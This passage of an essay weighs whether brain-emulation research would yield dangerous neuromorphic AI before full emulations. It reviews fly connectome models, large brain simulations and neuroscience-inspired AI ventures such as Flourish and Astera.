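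A commenter on the essay suggested that many short-lived copies might still do valuable work together. Each copy would start from the same saved state, work on a small piece of a problem and pass on the result. To judge the copies' work, people might trust a copy of someone they knew more than they would trust an AI. If this worked, the research would become useful well before it produced a complete emulation.

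Benson-Tilsen doubted that thirty-second copies could tell good work from bad, and expected a group of them to either let serious mistakes through or reject nearly everything. Copies lasting five or ten hours made the idea "plausible-ish", and a month would probably be enough. To save time, a project might brief one copy for eight hours, save its state and start many others from there. These figures are guesses. Benson-Tilsen also thought that a copy that stayed human for six months would be about as hard to make as one that did so indefinitely. The important question is therefore how much harder a ten-hour copy would be to make than a thirty-second one, because a copy that lasts a working day already needs some of the slower processes that researchers find hardest to measure.

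### An enlarged mouse cortex

A careful project would begin with small animals. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, calls studying a small worm the "most scientifically grounded and promising path" to emulation. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons would probably cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and would help show which biological details are essential. Another commenter on the essay proposed moving from flies to mice and then to small primates. Each stage would give quick feedback, and ordinary scientists could check each copy with a set of tests. The commenter was highly confident that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence, no matter how long it ran.

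Benson-Tilsen worries about what others could do with the mouse emulation, however cautious the original team was. While that team worked its way up to a human brain, someone else could take the emulation, or rebuild it by similar methods, enlarge its cortex many times over and train the result with machine learning. If a mouse cortex proved inadequate, the next team could try the small primate, and then perhaps a chimpanzee.

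The computing power needed just to run such a model would be within reach. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain with simplified neurons would need about 10^14 arithmetic operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. The largest chip in their comparison holds 288 gigabytes, so four to seven of them could hold the mouse model. If memory grew in proportion, a model a thousand times larger would need several thousand chips, fewer than the roughly 14,000 processors the Fudan team used. Training it would take far more computing power, and moving data between so many chips would slow it down.

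The mouse's contribution is harder to identify. If the enlarged cortex learned by the mouse's own plasticity rules, researchers would first have to work out those rules, which is one of the hardest parts of the project. If developers used standard machine learning instead, they would need only the wiring and the neuron models, which researchers could obtain sooner. But the copied structure might then add little beyond what ordinary networks of the same size can do. The scenario is most worrying if the mouse's wiring makes standard training much more effective, which is still speculation.

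A reader of the 2011 workshop's report objected that going from good models of neurons to neuromorphic AI might be about as hard as going from transistors to ordinary AI, because the parts still have to be assembled into a mind. Another reader replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for building intelligence, that the brain shows how to connect them, and that some of its subsystems are fairly simple.

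The reply works better for a mouse cortex, which comes already connected, than for a single neuron. Benson-Tilsen counts an accurate long-term simulation of one neuron as a partial emulation, but a developer who had one would still have most of the work to do. A repeated circuit is a stronger example, because some advocates hope to make emulation easier by modelling one small column of cortex in detail and copying the model throughout the cortex. If one model worked in so many places, AI developers might also be able to use it in their own systems.

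### Copying without understanding

A project might try to avoid these dangers by copying a brain without understanding any of it. Benson-Tilsen imagines a scanner that records every atom in a human brain and a computer that simulates them all. The team would make no simplified models of neurons, extract no algorithms, and disband without sharing anything if the simulation failed.

Benson-Tilsen thinks this would fail in practice because nobody could do it without shortcuts. A real project would have to test small pieces, build partial models and train them where data were missing. The essay offers little argument for this, but Benson-Tilsen points out that people who think emulation is easier than it looks usually propose ways to leave out details. Sandberg and Bostrom's trade-off between computing power and understanding supports the point. Benson-Tilsen adds that a method for copying a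 whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, probably much earlier. Even a team that understood nothing would therefore have made the tools for a partial emulation.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, considers it totally impractical to emulate a brain without understanding it. In reply to the essay, he compared this to running an old video game by simulating every transistor in the machine, which would be too slow on the fastest modern computer even for the very simple 1972 game *Pong*.

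The example comes from an update to Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which draws on a 2011 magazine article. The article also describes an attempt to reproduce the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, exactly. The console's processor ran at about 3 megahertz, but the exact copy struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster. Less exact copies had run well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s, although many games needed small corrections. Byrnes guesses that implementing the brain's learning algorithms directly would likewise take perhaps a hundred times less computing than simulating the neurons that run them, though he says he gives no justification for the figure.

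The *Pong* example is out of date. According to Emulation General Wiki's *Discrete circuitry-based arcade games*, the program in question simulates each logic chip rather than each transistor, and *Pong* now also works in MAME, a widely used arcade emulator. MAME's change notes, on JAMMAPlay's *Pong (Rev E)*, describe a model of the delays in the game's logic gates (the small circuits that combine signals). Arcade Database rates the emulation "Good" as of May 2026. Special hardware can also help. NESdev Wiki's *6502* describes a reconfigurable chip that imitates a 1970s processor fast enough to replace the original in several home computers.

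These cases also suggest an option between simulating every detail and understanding the whole system. Someone who models *Pong* gate by gate has to know what a gate does but not how the game works. An emulation team could treat neurons the same way if brains have the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom require. By Byrnes's own estimate, simulating each signal that crosses a synapse with one arithmetic operation would take at most about 10^14 operations per second for a human brain. That is roughly what one high-end gaming processor can do, though storing all the synapses would take far more memory than it has. If neurons need a much more detailed model, the simulation could again be infeasible. The objection is therefore stronger against very detailed copying than against copying without understanding.

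Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at human emulation would produce dangerous capabilities before it produced an emulation, but he expects them to come mainly from people working out how the cortex learns. If he is right, premise 1 still holds, but the makers of neuromorphic AI would understand its learning algorithm fairly well, which weakens the claim that they would barely understand what they had built. He also argues, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, that some work on connectomes could be valuable for safety.

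### Having the data without a theory

Engineers can inspect every number a language model's units compute, but they still have no general theory of its intelligence. One commenter cited this as a reason to doubt that a neuron-level brain emulation would lead to breakthroughs in AI.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested a version of this idea on the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They used a simulation that enthusiasts had built by photographing the chip and tracing its 3,510 transistors. It was accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They studied it with common neuroscience methods, such as analysing its wiring, recording its activity and disabling one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 had no effect. Removing some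 of the others stopped only one game. These transistors performed simple operations such as addition, but a researcher could mistake one for a "Donkey Kong transistor". None of the methods produced an explanation of the chip close to the one engineering students learn.

The study is good evidence that a working copy and complete data do not automatically provide a theory. It also shows that people can copy a system accurately without first having a theory of the whole, at least when its parts are simple and predictable, as transistors are and neurons are not. This does not lessen Benson-Tilsen's concern about an enlarged mouse cortex, which wouldn't require a theory either, because someone would only have to copy the cortex, make it bigger and train it.

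AI developers could use a copied cortex without understanding it if it responded to enlargement and training as a neural network does. Enlarging a neural network and training it on more data often improves it, even when nobody can explain the result. But a copied cortex might be more like a processor, which would not improve if someone added transistors at random. Developers would then have to discover its design first, and a partial emulation would be much less useful to them.

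### A sealed project

Secrecy is the remaining way to keep partial results from AI developers. A single well-funded organisation could do all the research itself, publish nothing and reveal its work only once it had a complete human emulation.

Benson-Tilsen thinks practical difficulties make this unlikely. The project would have to stay sealed for many years while building something far more complex than anything humans have made. Staff could leave and take methods with them, and learning that a technique works could encourage outsiders to develop it themselves. The field is also so small that a sealed project would have to recruit many of the people in it or train replacements, and either would be hard to hide.

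Secrecy would also slow the research. Benson-Tilsen sees the same dilemma in AI safety, where researchers who share what they learn about intelligence may help others build dangerous systems, but a small group that shares nothing is unlikely to solve the problem alone. An emulation project would face this choice with every new scanning method and neuron model. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend dedicated research organisations and start-ups for the large engineering tasks, which would bring more of the work together, but they don't propose keeping it secret.

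Benson-Tilsen allows that a sealed project might make sense in one situation, where another group has already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but has not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to leak. It could also build on those algorithms, which would shorten the time it had to stay sealed.

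## What brain models built so far can do, and how well they are understood

Benson-Tilsen's argument assumes that a partial copy of a brain can be useful to people who don't understand it. Researchers have built several partial copies, mostly of fruit fly brains, so we can check where each model's abilities came from and how well its makers could explain them.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

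Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain using little more than its wiring diagram. They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from a connectome called FlyWire. To decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits others, they used software that predicts from microscope images which chemical the neuron releases. Other values, such as the voltage at which a neuron fires, came from earlier experiments and models and were the same for every neuron. They adjusted only one number, the strength assigned to each synapse, and did not train the model.

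The neurons are of the leaky integrate-and-fire kind. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, who fitted the model onto 12 of Intel's brain-like chips, give its equations in a compact form. With time in milliseconds, they are

dv/dt = (g − v)/20

dg/dt = −g/5

Here v is the neuron's voltage above its resting value, in millivolts, and g is the input still acting on it. When v passes 7, the neuron fires, and both numbers return to zero and stay there for 2.2 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 for every synapse between the two cells, rising if the upstream neuron is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory.

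Suppose that a resting neuron receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses, so that g jumps to 27.5. The computer advances time in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In the first step, v rises by 0.1 × 27.5/20, or 0.1375 millivolts, and g falls by 0.1 × 27.5/5, or 0.55, to 26.95. The second step adds about 0.134 to v. After about 9 milliseconds v peaks at 4.3 millivolts, below the 7 needed to fire, and then falls. If two such spikes had arrived together, g would have started at 55, and the neuron would have fired after about 4 milliseconds. A single spike needs at least 162 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, and most connections in the model have fewer than 100.

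Every simulated neuron follows the same equations regardless of its shape or type, and its activity never changes its connections.

The model still reproduced some of a fly's behaviour. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the reflex depends on the fly's particular wiring.

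They also compared the model with living flies by using light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%, because most types don't lift the proboscis. Its more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that do, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% matched the experiments, or 84% without the 106 light tests.

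Some of the predictions were new. Earlier research had suggested that one class of taste neurons helps attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar was strong, and experiments on flies confirmed both results.

The team could explain a good deal of this because they could silence any simulated neuron and see what changed, although they did not fully understand the model. The model also helped them understand real flies. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, for example, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and this turned out to be true in flies. Shiu and colleagues traced the difference to three inhibitory neurons, but they have not yet tested that explanation in a living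 fly.

The model's failures also have explanations. Its neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. This led the model to predict wrongly that one inhibitory cell type would not trigger feeding. It also made a wrong prediction about a cell type that probably communicates through neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model omits. The model depends on a guess that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits. When the team assumed instead that glutamate excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false alarms in the light tests rose from 1% to 16%.

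The tests cover only a small part of the brain. Even strong sugar stimulation activated just 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the model. A good score on feeding and grooming is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the model is accurate.

### Wiring from the fly, values from training

Giving every neuron the same properties works less well for vision, because detecting motion requires some cells to respond later than others. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues therefore combined measured wiring with trained values in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They took the connections among 64 types of neuron from partial maps of the fly's visual system and assumed that the same pattern repeats across the eye. This gave a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They also assumed that all neurons of a type respond at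 the same speed and have the same resting voltage, and that all synapses between the same two types are equally strong.

That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome. The team used deep learning to adjust the 734 until a small second network could use the simulated neurons' activity to work out how things were moving in film clips. The training used no recordings of real neurons, so the team could use those recordings to test the model.

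The team trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more to brightening or darkening for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. They also correctly identified the fly's two main classes of motion-detecting neuron, T4 and T5.

The network needed both the measured wiring and the training. With the measured wiring but random values instead of trained ones, it predicted the responses to brightening and darkening correctly but the direction of motion poorly. It predicted neural activity poorly overall when it was trained with only a rough outline of which cell types connect. It also did badly when the team treated all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another, which is close to what Shiu's model does.

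The 50 versions are also a small test of Benson-Tilsen's objection that training improves a model's ability faster than its likeness to a brain. One kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. In some versions it did the same, in others it responded to downward motion, and in others it had no preferred direction. The average errors of these groups on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, a spread of about 1%, so a developer who cared only about performance would hardly have noticed which versions had the fly's mechanism.

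Still, the versions that did the task better were, on average, more realistic. Keeping only the versions that matched a single measurement, this neuron's preference for upward motion, was also enough to give two other cell types their correct responses. The objection is therefore weaker where researchers can record even a few of the right neurons, as they can in flies.

Lappalainen and colleagues could explain the result in detail. In the best versions of their model, a T4 neuron receives fast excitation from one point in the fly's view and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point. When something moves in the preferred direction, the excitation arrives before the inhibition can cancel it. Experiments had already found this arrangement. The model also predicted that T4 neurons with the same preferred direction excite one another.

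The method may work in other brains, because each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. In a separate test on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, the team kept only the pattern of connections between units and retrained everything else. The activity of the retrained units matched the originals with a correlation of 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did.

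A wiring diagram can also help people understand a circuit without simulating it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections of six other cell types in the fly's visual system to predict that these cells help the fly recognise shapes by responding to the orientation of nearby edges.

### The embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, connected Shiu's model to a simulated body. In the company's video, the simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom away virtual dust, walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes how the company presented this work.

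Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes information between the brain model and the body. Sugar on a leg, for instance, activates the model's taste neurons. The software then reads the activity of a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The selected neurons control turning, forward speed, grooming and feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate how real flies walk, convert the commands into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each of the selected neurons affects the body. The team also attached Lappalainen's visual network, but calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly influences the fly's behavior.

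The fly's wiring thus helps determine when the simulated fly turns, grooms and eats, while trained software controls its walking. Eon itself cautions against treating the result as proof that structure alone can produce the full range of a fly's behaviour.

News reports often say that the embodied fly is 91% accurate. RoboHorizon's *EON Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain, and It Actually Works* (2026) attributes the figure to Eon's founder, Michael Andregg, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) applies it to walking and grooming. Eon's technical account doesn't mention it. The figure most likely comes from Shiu's 2024 paper, where 91% of the 164 predictions matched experiments. Those predictions were about a brain model without a body, and most were about whether activating one type of neuron would lift the proboscis. If the figure does come from that paper, it doesn't measure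 how well the simulated fly walks or finds food. Launch material on Human Progress also credits the 2024 model with 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, which probably refers to the 101 correct answers out of 106.

Lifelike walking is weak evidence that a brain model resembles a brain. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* with a deliberately absurd model that gave a fly's body the brain of a roundworm, which has no legs. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The model walked like a fly. They argue that because all the learning took place in the artificial network, a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, though they don't report trying this.

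They direct the criticism at models that people call "emulations" or "uploads", and cite the post in which Eon's co-founder announced the fly. The criticism applies fully to the fly's walking but less to its grooming and feeding, because Eon used neurons that experiments had linked to those actions, and Shiu had already shown that shuffling the connection strengths destroys the feeding reflex. A useful further test would be to shuffle the embodied fly's wiring and see whether it still found the food.

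A model of the brain alone may also leave out much of what controls an insect. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a June 2026 map suggesting that a fly's behaviour depends on many local circuits spread through its nervous system. Eon's model lacks the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, and uses trained controllers in its place.

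### A fly in Minecraft

On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Programmers had it running in games within days. IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) covered a Minecraft version, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported versions for Doom and Super Mario 64.

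*The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) explains how the Minecraft version works. The developer downloaded the public data, discarded connections with fewer than five synapses and gave every neuron the same simple equations that Shiu used. The remaining 6.3 million connections come with the game add-on in a compressed file of about 23 megabytes.

These projects are poor evidence that a fly's brain can play games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of one, in which a simulated fly plays a rhythm game, said that it was tuned to a single track, failed on others and made little use of visual input. In such cases, most of the skill comes from how the programmer trained the model.

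Amateur projects built with the fly brain map are evidence of how fast brain data spreads. Making the map took specialised microscopes and, according to Nexithon Technologies, an estimated 44 person-years of proofreading. Once it was public, amateurs took less than two weeks to build things with it that its makers had not planned. This supports the idea that someone will use whatever brain research makes available, although the amateurs were working for fun and gained no useful ability from it.

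### Predicting a mouse's neurons

No complete wiring map of a mouse brain exists, so the leading predictive models of the mouse visual cortex start from recorded activity. The deep network mentioned earlier predicts how a mouse's neurons will respond to new films. Unlike Shiu's model, it copies no wiring from a brain, and nearly all of its values were learned in training. It takes no actions in response to the films.

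Combining such recordings with the wiring of the same neurons would better constrain models. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, datasets that include both structure and activity from one animal are exceptionally rare, and those that exist often lack the molecular details a model needs.

Whether the makers of the mouse network understand the visual cortex depends on what counts as understanding. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) propose a practical standard, by which researchers understand a circuit if they can simulate its activity, predict the effect of silencing a neuron or cutting a connection, and generate realistic new wiring diagrams of the same kind. Jain and Lichtman argue that evolution has left brains too complicated for a simple explanation that a person could work out by hand.

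The proposal suits neuroscience, but an accurate copy of a brain would meet most of the standard even if nobody could explain the copy's choices. The standard would therefore nearly define away the worry about neuromorphic AI. If a team can find out what a copy will do only by running it, it would have to test the copy in every situation that matters, including those where a mistake would be serious.

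### A hundred trillion synapses

The largest simulation so far, reported in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), ran on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It has as many neurons as the Fudan model and about twice as many synapses (100 trillion).

Very little of this network came from measurements of a brain. The team divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks. MRI scans showed how strongly nerve fibres link the blocks and how much grey matter each block contains, which determined its number of neurons. The team used a standard circuit of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in each block, and the program drew the strength and delay of each synapse at random. Twenty thousand blocks form at most about 400 million pairs, so each measured link corresponds to at least 250,000 simulated synapses on average.

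The program saves memory by discarding a neuron's synapses and creating them again each time the neuron fires. It can do this because the synapses come from a random-number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. The synapses therefore contain very little information. This method would not work for a measured connectome, because no short procedure could regenerate connections that depend on one animal's genes and history.

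Feng and colleagues simulated resting activity in a normal and an epileptic brain, and showed the firing of 5,638 neurons from a region of cortex that handles touch. The two conditions looked different, which may be useful for medical research. But the network had no body or task, and received only random background input. The team also acknowledges a mismatch between the simulation's output and the signals that MRI scanners record from active brains.

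Such a network's lack of intelligence is not surprising. A large language model also begins as an enormous network of random numbers, and it produces gibberish until training adjusts them. A brain gets its particular connections from genes, development and experience. The simulation included these only in rough outline and had no training to replace them. Shiu's model is hundreds of thousands of times smaller, yet it responds recognisably to simulated sugar because its connections are copied from an actual fly.

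### What none of the models learns

| Model | Taken from an animal | Set by training | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain (2024) | Connections between individual neurons | Nothing | Feeding and grooming reflexes |
| Fly visual network (2024) | Connections between cell types, repeated across the eye | 734 values | Detected motion |
| Embodied fly (2026) | The same connections as the 2024 brain | Walking controllers and the visual network | Walked to food, groomed and ate |
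| Mouse visual cortex | Recordings of about 67,000 neurons | Nearly everything | Predicted responses to new films |
| CerebroSim (2026) | Grey matter and fibre links from MRI | Nothing | Resting activity |

None of these models learns from experience. Engineers trained three of them, wholly or partly, but the brain models don't keep changing their own connections as an animal's brain does. Eon says its fly largely lacks plasticity and learning, as well as hunger and other internal states. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because they judged that biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

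This fits Benson-Tilsen's expectation that researchers would capture the brain's wiring well before the slower processes that learning depends on. It also explains why the early results have been little use to AI developers. Evolution built a fly's feeding reflex into its wiring, so copying the wiring is enough to reproduce the reflex. Mammals depend much more on learning. Engineers could already write a program that turns towards sugar or detects motion, and no brain model has yet given them an ability they lacked.

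Lappalainen's network shows a way around the missing plasticity, which is to use ordinary deep learning to fill in the values that nobody has measured. Someone could try the same with a mouse cortex, as in Benson-Tilsen's scenario. The fly network was easier because researchers already knew that the circuit detects motion, so they knew what to train it on. The function of a piece of cortex is less clear. A developer could still train a cortex-based network on any profitable task, but the fly experiments don't show whether copied wiring would do better than an ordinary network of the same size.

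So far, the makers of these models have had a fairly good understanding of the parts they tested, which counts against the claim that copying produces systems nobody can explain. But they chose those parts because other scientists had already studied them for decades. Shiu and colleagues picked feeding and grooming for their well-known inputs and outputs, and Lappalainen and colleagues picked motion detection for similar reasons. Circuits that nobody has explained yet would be a harder test. Seung's prediction about shape recognition comes closest, since he made it from the wiring before anyone had confirmed what the cells involved do.

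## Whether AI developers use what brain research finds

No brain model has yet given AI developers an ability they lacked, but premise 2 is about what they would do with a useful finding. In the past, developers have taken simple ideas from neuroscience, changed them freely and ignored most of the detail. Since late 2025, however, two well-funded organisations have set out to discover how the brain works and build AI from what they learn.

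### Loose borrowing

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), by Zador, Fellous and colleagues, grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop. It makes a very strong claim for the influence of neuroscience, tracing the major advances in AI to it, from the first artificial neurons in the 1940s to the attention mechanism in today's language models. Two of its examples, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning, have well-documented histories.

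In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in one small part of the animal's view. Kunihiko Fukushima built an image-recognition network on this idea in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun's team trained a practical version to read handwritten digits. In these convolutional networks, the cells in a layer are identical copies that respond to different patches of the image. The real cells in the 1959 study differed in shape, in which eye they responded to, and in the size of their patch, which ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the cat's view.

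The unrealistic assumption that every position in an image uses the same filter is a large part of what made the networks practical. Suppose a layer examines a 28 by 28 pixel image through 5 by 5 pixel patches. A patch can be in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so a layer with a different filter at each position would have to learn 576 × 25 = 14,400 numbers. A layer that uses the same filter at every position has to learn only 25.

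In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of the theory, were also interested in how animals learn that a signal predicts a reward. Their temporal-difference rule adjusts V(s), the program's estimate of the reward it can expect from situation s onward:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward the program receives on moving to the next situation s′, γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets how fast the program learns. Suppose the program's estimate for its current situation is 5 points, and it receives no reward on moving to a situation with an estimate of 8. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, it raises its estimate for the first situation from 5 to 5.3.

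Sutton and Barto published one account of animal conditioning in 1981 and another in 1990, based on largely the same experiments. Only the second used the temporal-difference rule, which they had worked out in the meantime by clarifying the engineering problem. The animal data had evidently not been enough to suggest it. Neuroscientists later found that some dopamine neurons signal something very like the rule's prediction error. Zador and colleagues list the rule among neuroscience's contributions to AI, although they acknowledge that Sutton and Barto reached it independently.

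In both cases engineers used an idea that can be stated in a sentence or two, and nobody needed a connectome to find it. The computer scientist Shimon Ullman describes deep networks as a "highly reductionist approach" to modelling the circuits of the cortex. Developers have never had to use the kind of detailed data that an emulation project would produce, so this history is weak evidence about whether they could.

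Thirty years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's paper and LeCun's network, which is one example of how long it can take AI developers to use a finding about the brain. In the earlier illustration of arrival dates, a delay that long would put neuromorphic AI in 2080, twenty years after the emulation. Slow computers probably explain much of the historical delay, so thirty years is likely too long an estimate for a modern laboratory.

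### What researchers have measured

Nobody seems to have measured directly how much current AI research draws on neuroscience. The closest studies measure AI's influence on neuroscience instead. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) found that the fields cited by AI-related neuroscience papers and those cited by other neuroscience papers grew more similar over time. A follow-up, *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025), found that citations to the AI-related papers spread only to a limited extent across the rest of neuroscience.

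Neuroscientists make heavy use of AI. According to The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years* (2025), the most-cited papers reflect a surge of AI research within neuroscience. Neuroscientists also use Google's AI software to trace neurons in microscope images.

The only evidence in the other direction is testimony. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues wrote that exchange between the fields had become much less common as both grew more complex. Hassabis was well placed to know, having co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. Nine years later, Zador and colleagues still call the fields "only loosely interconnected". Both groups want closer ties, which gives them a reason to emphasise the gap, but they would also have had good reason to cite recent cases of transfer if there had been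 many.

### The Human Brain Project's machines

The EU-funded Human Brain Project (2013–2023) is the clearest case of a brain simulation programme that also produced computing technology. Its founder, Henry Markram, said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the cellular level within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes how it fell short. In 2014 its leaders cut much of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. It produced detailed brain atlases and medical tools, but no simulation of the whole brain.

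It also produced two families of brain-like computers. SpiNNaker machines link many small digital processors that exchange brief messages, much as neurons exchange spikes. One had a million processor cores and was the largest neuromorphic platform built up to that time, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. BrainScaleS uses analogue circuits whose voltages behave like those of neurons.

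Companies have taken an interest in both SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project celebrates successful completion* (2023) reports that the Dresden company SpiNNcloud Systems is selling the second generation of SpiNNaker for AI applications. According to *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the Human Brain Project's own final report, BMW and the chipmaker Infineon are running pilot projects with SpiNNcloud. BrainScaleS has supported industrial research outside neuroscience, on cleaning up signals in optical communication.

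These machines are neuromorphic hardware, not neuromorphic AI. Their designers copied the way neurons communicate, which can save energy, but not what any brain has learned or how it learns. A SpiNNaker program could do the same things on ordinary processors, so by the removal test its abilities don't come from the brain. If somebody ran a copied cortex, or a learning algorithm taken from a cortex, on the same machine, the result would be neuromorphic AI, and the efficient hardware might make it cheaper to run.

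The project's robotics work came closer to neuromorphic AI. Teams in Spain and Italy gave robots detailed simulations of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and the hippocampus, which helps an animal find its way. The final report presents this as research and mentions no company that sells it. The spin-offs in the report work on brain-like computers, models of patients' brains, spinal stimulation and implants for blind people.

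Calling the hardware a byproduct is also slightly misleading, because the Human Brain Project's original plan included computers modelled on the brain. An emulation programme can evidently produce useful technology even if the emulation fails. But industry adopted hardware that engineers had set out to build for computing, and did not find a use for the brain data alone. The project is therefore better evidence that companies will use efficient hardware than that they will use partial brain models.

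### Flourish

Flourish, a company that Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams founded in 2025, wants to find what it calls the brain's "core algorithm". Reardon led the creation of Microsoft's Internet Explorer before becoming a neuroscientist, and Williams is a former Amazon executive. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $2.5 billion in June 2026 and that Bezos supplied about a fifth of the $500 million.

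Flourish mainly aims to save energy. It estimates that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) gives a target of 20 to 50 watts for the company's planned system. The estimate puts the graphics card at about 600 watts, so Flourish would have to cut the power by a factor of about 12 to 30. This comparison uses a single card, but the largest models run on many cards at once.

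To find the algorithm, Flourish plans an in-house neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. One focus will be cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many neuroscientists consider important for processing information. Some of the same data would be useful to emulation researchers who hoped to model one column and reuse it. According to Catalio Capital, one of its investors, Flourish also shares a co-founder, Joshua Vogelstein, with the Open Connectome Project.

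The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that Flourish plans to turn what it learns into new algorithms and architectures, not new chips. But the company is talking to a chipmaker about a processor that could run its model. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it plans to offer a continuously learning model for consumer devices, as well as software that reduces the data needed for training. Maps of cortical columns would not be enough for continuous learning, because they leave out the rules of plasticity. The laboratory was also still being planned in June, so the first product will probably be based more on existing ideas than on Flourish's own brain data.

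The Next Web found that Flourish had demonstrated no working model, benchmark result or product before the funding round. Just after the round closed, Tech Times also reported no working system that matched the company's ambitions. The valuation is weak evidence that the approach will work, partly because some investors have close ties to the founders. Reardon is a venture partner at Lux Capital, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), and Vogelstein is a venture partner at Catalio.

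Press reports on the funding describe a plan to save energy and data but no plan for safety. Finding a core algorithm would require some understanding, because the company would have to separate the algorithm from the biological detail around it. But knowing the learning algorithm would not reveal what a system had learned with it, just as it doesn't with language models. There may also be no single algorithm to find, as Tech Times cautions.

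### Astera

The Astera Institute, a research organisation founded in 2020, says much more about safety. In December 2025 it committed over $600 million to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for work on how the brain recognises faces (Astera, 2025). In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera's co-founder and chief executive, Jed McCaleb (2026), then promised more than $1 billion for AI inspired by the brain. George came from Google DeepMind. Both commitments cover about a decade.

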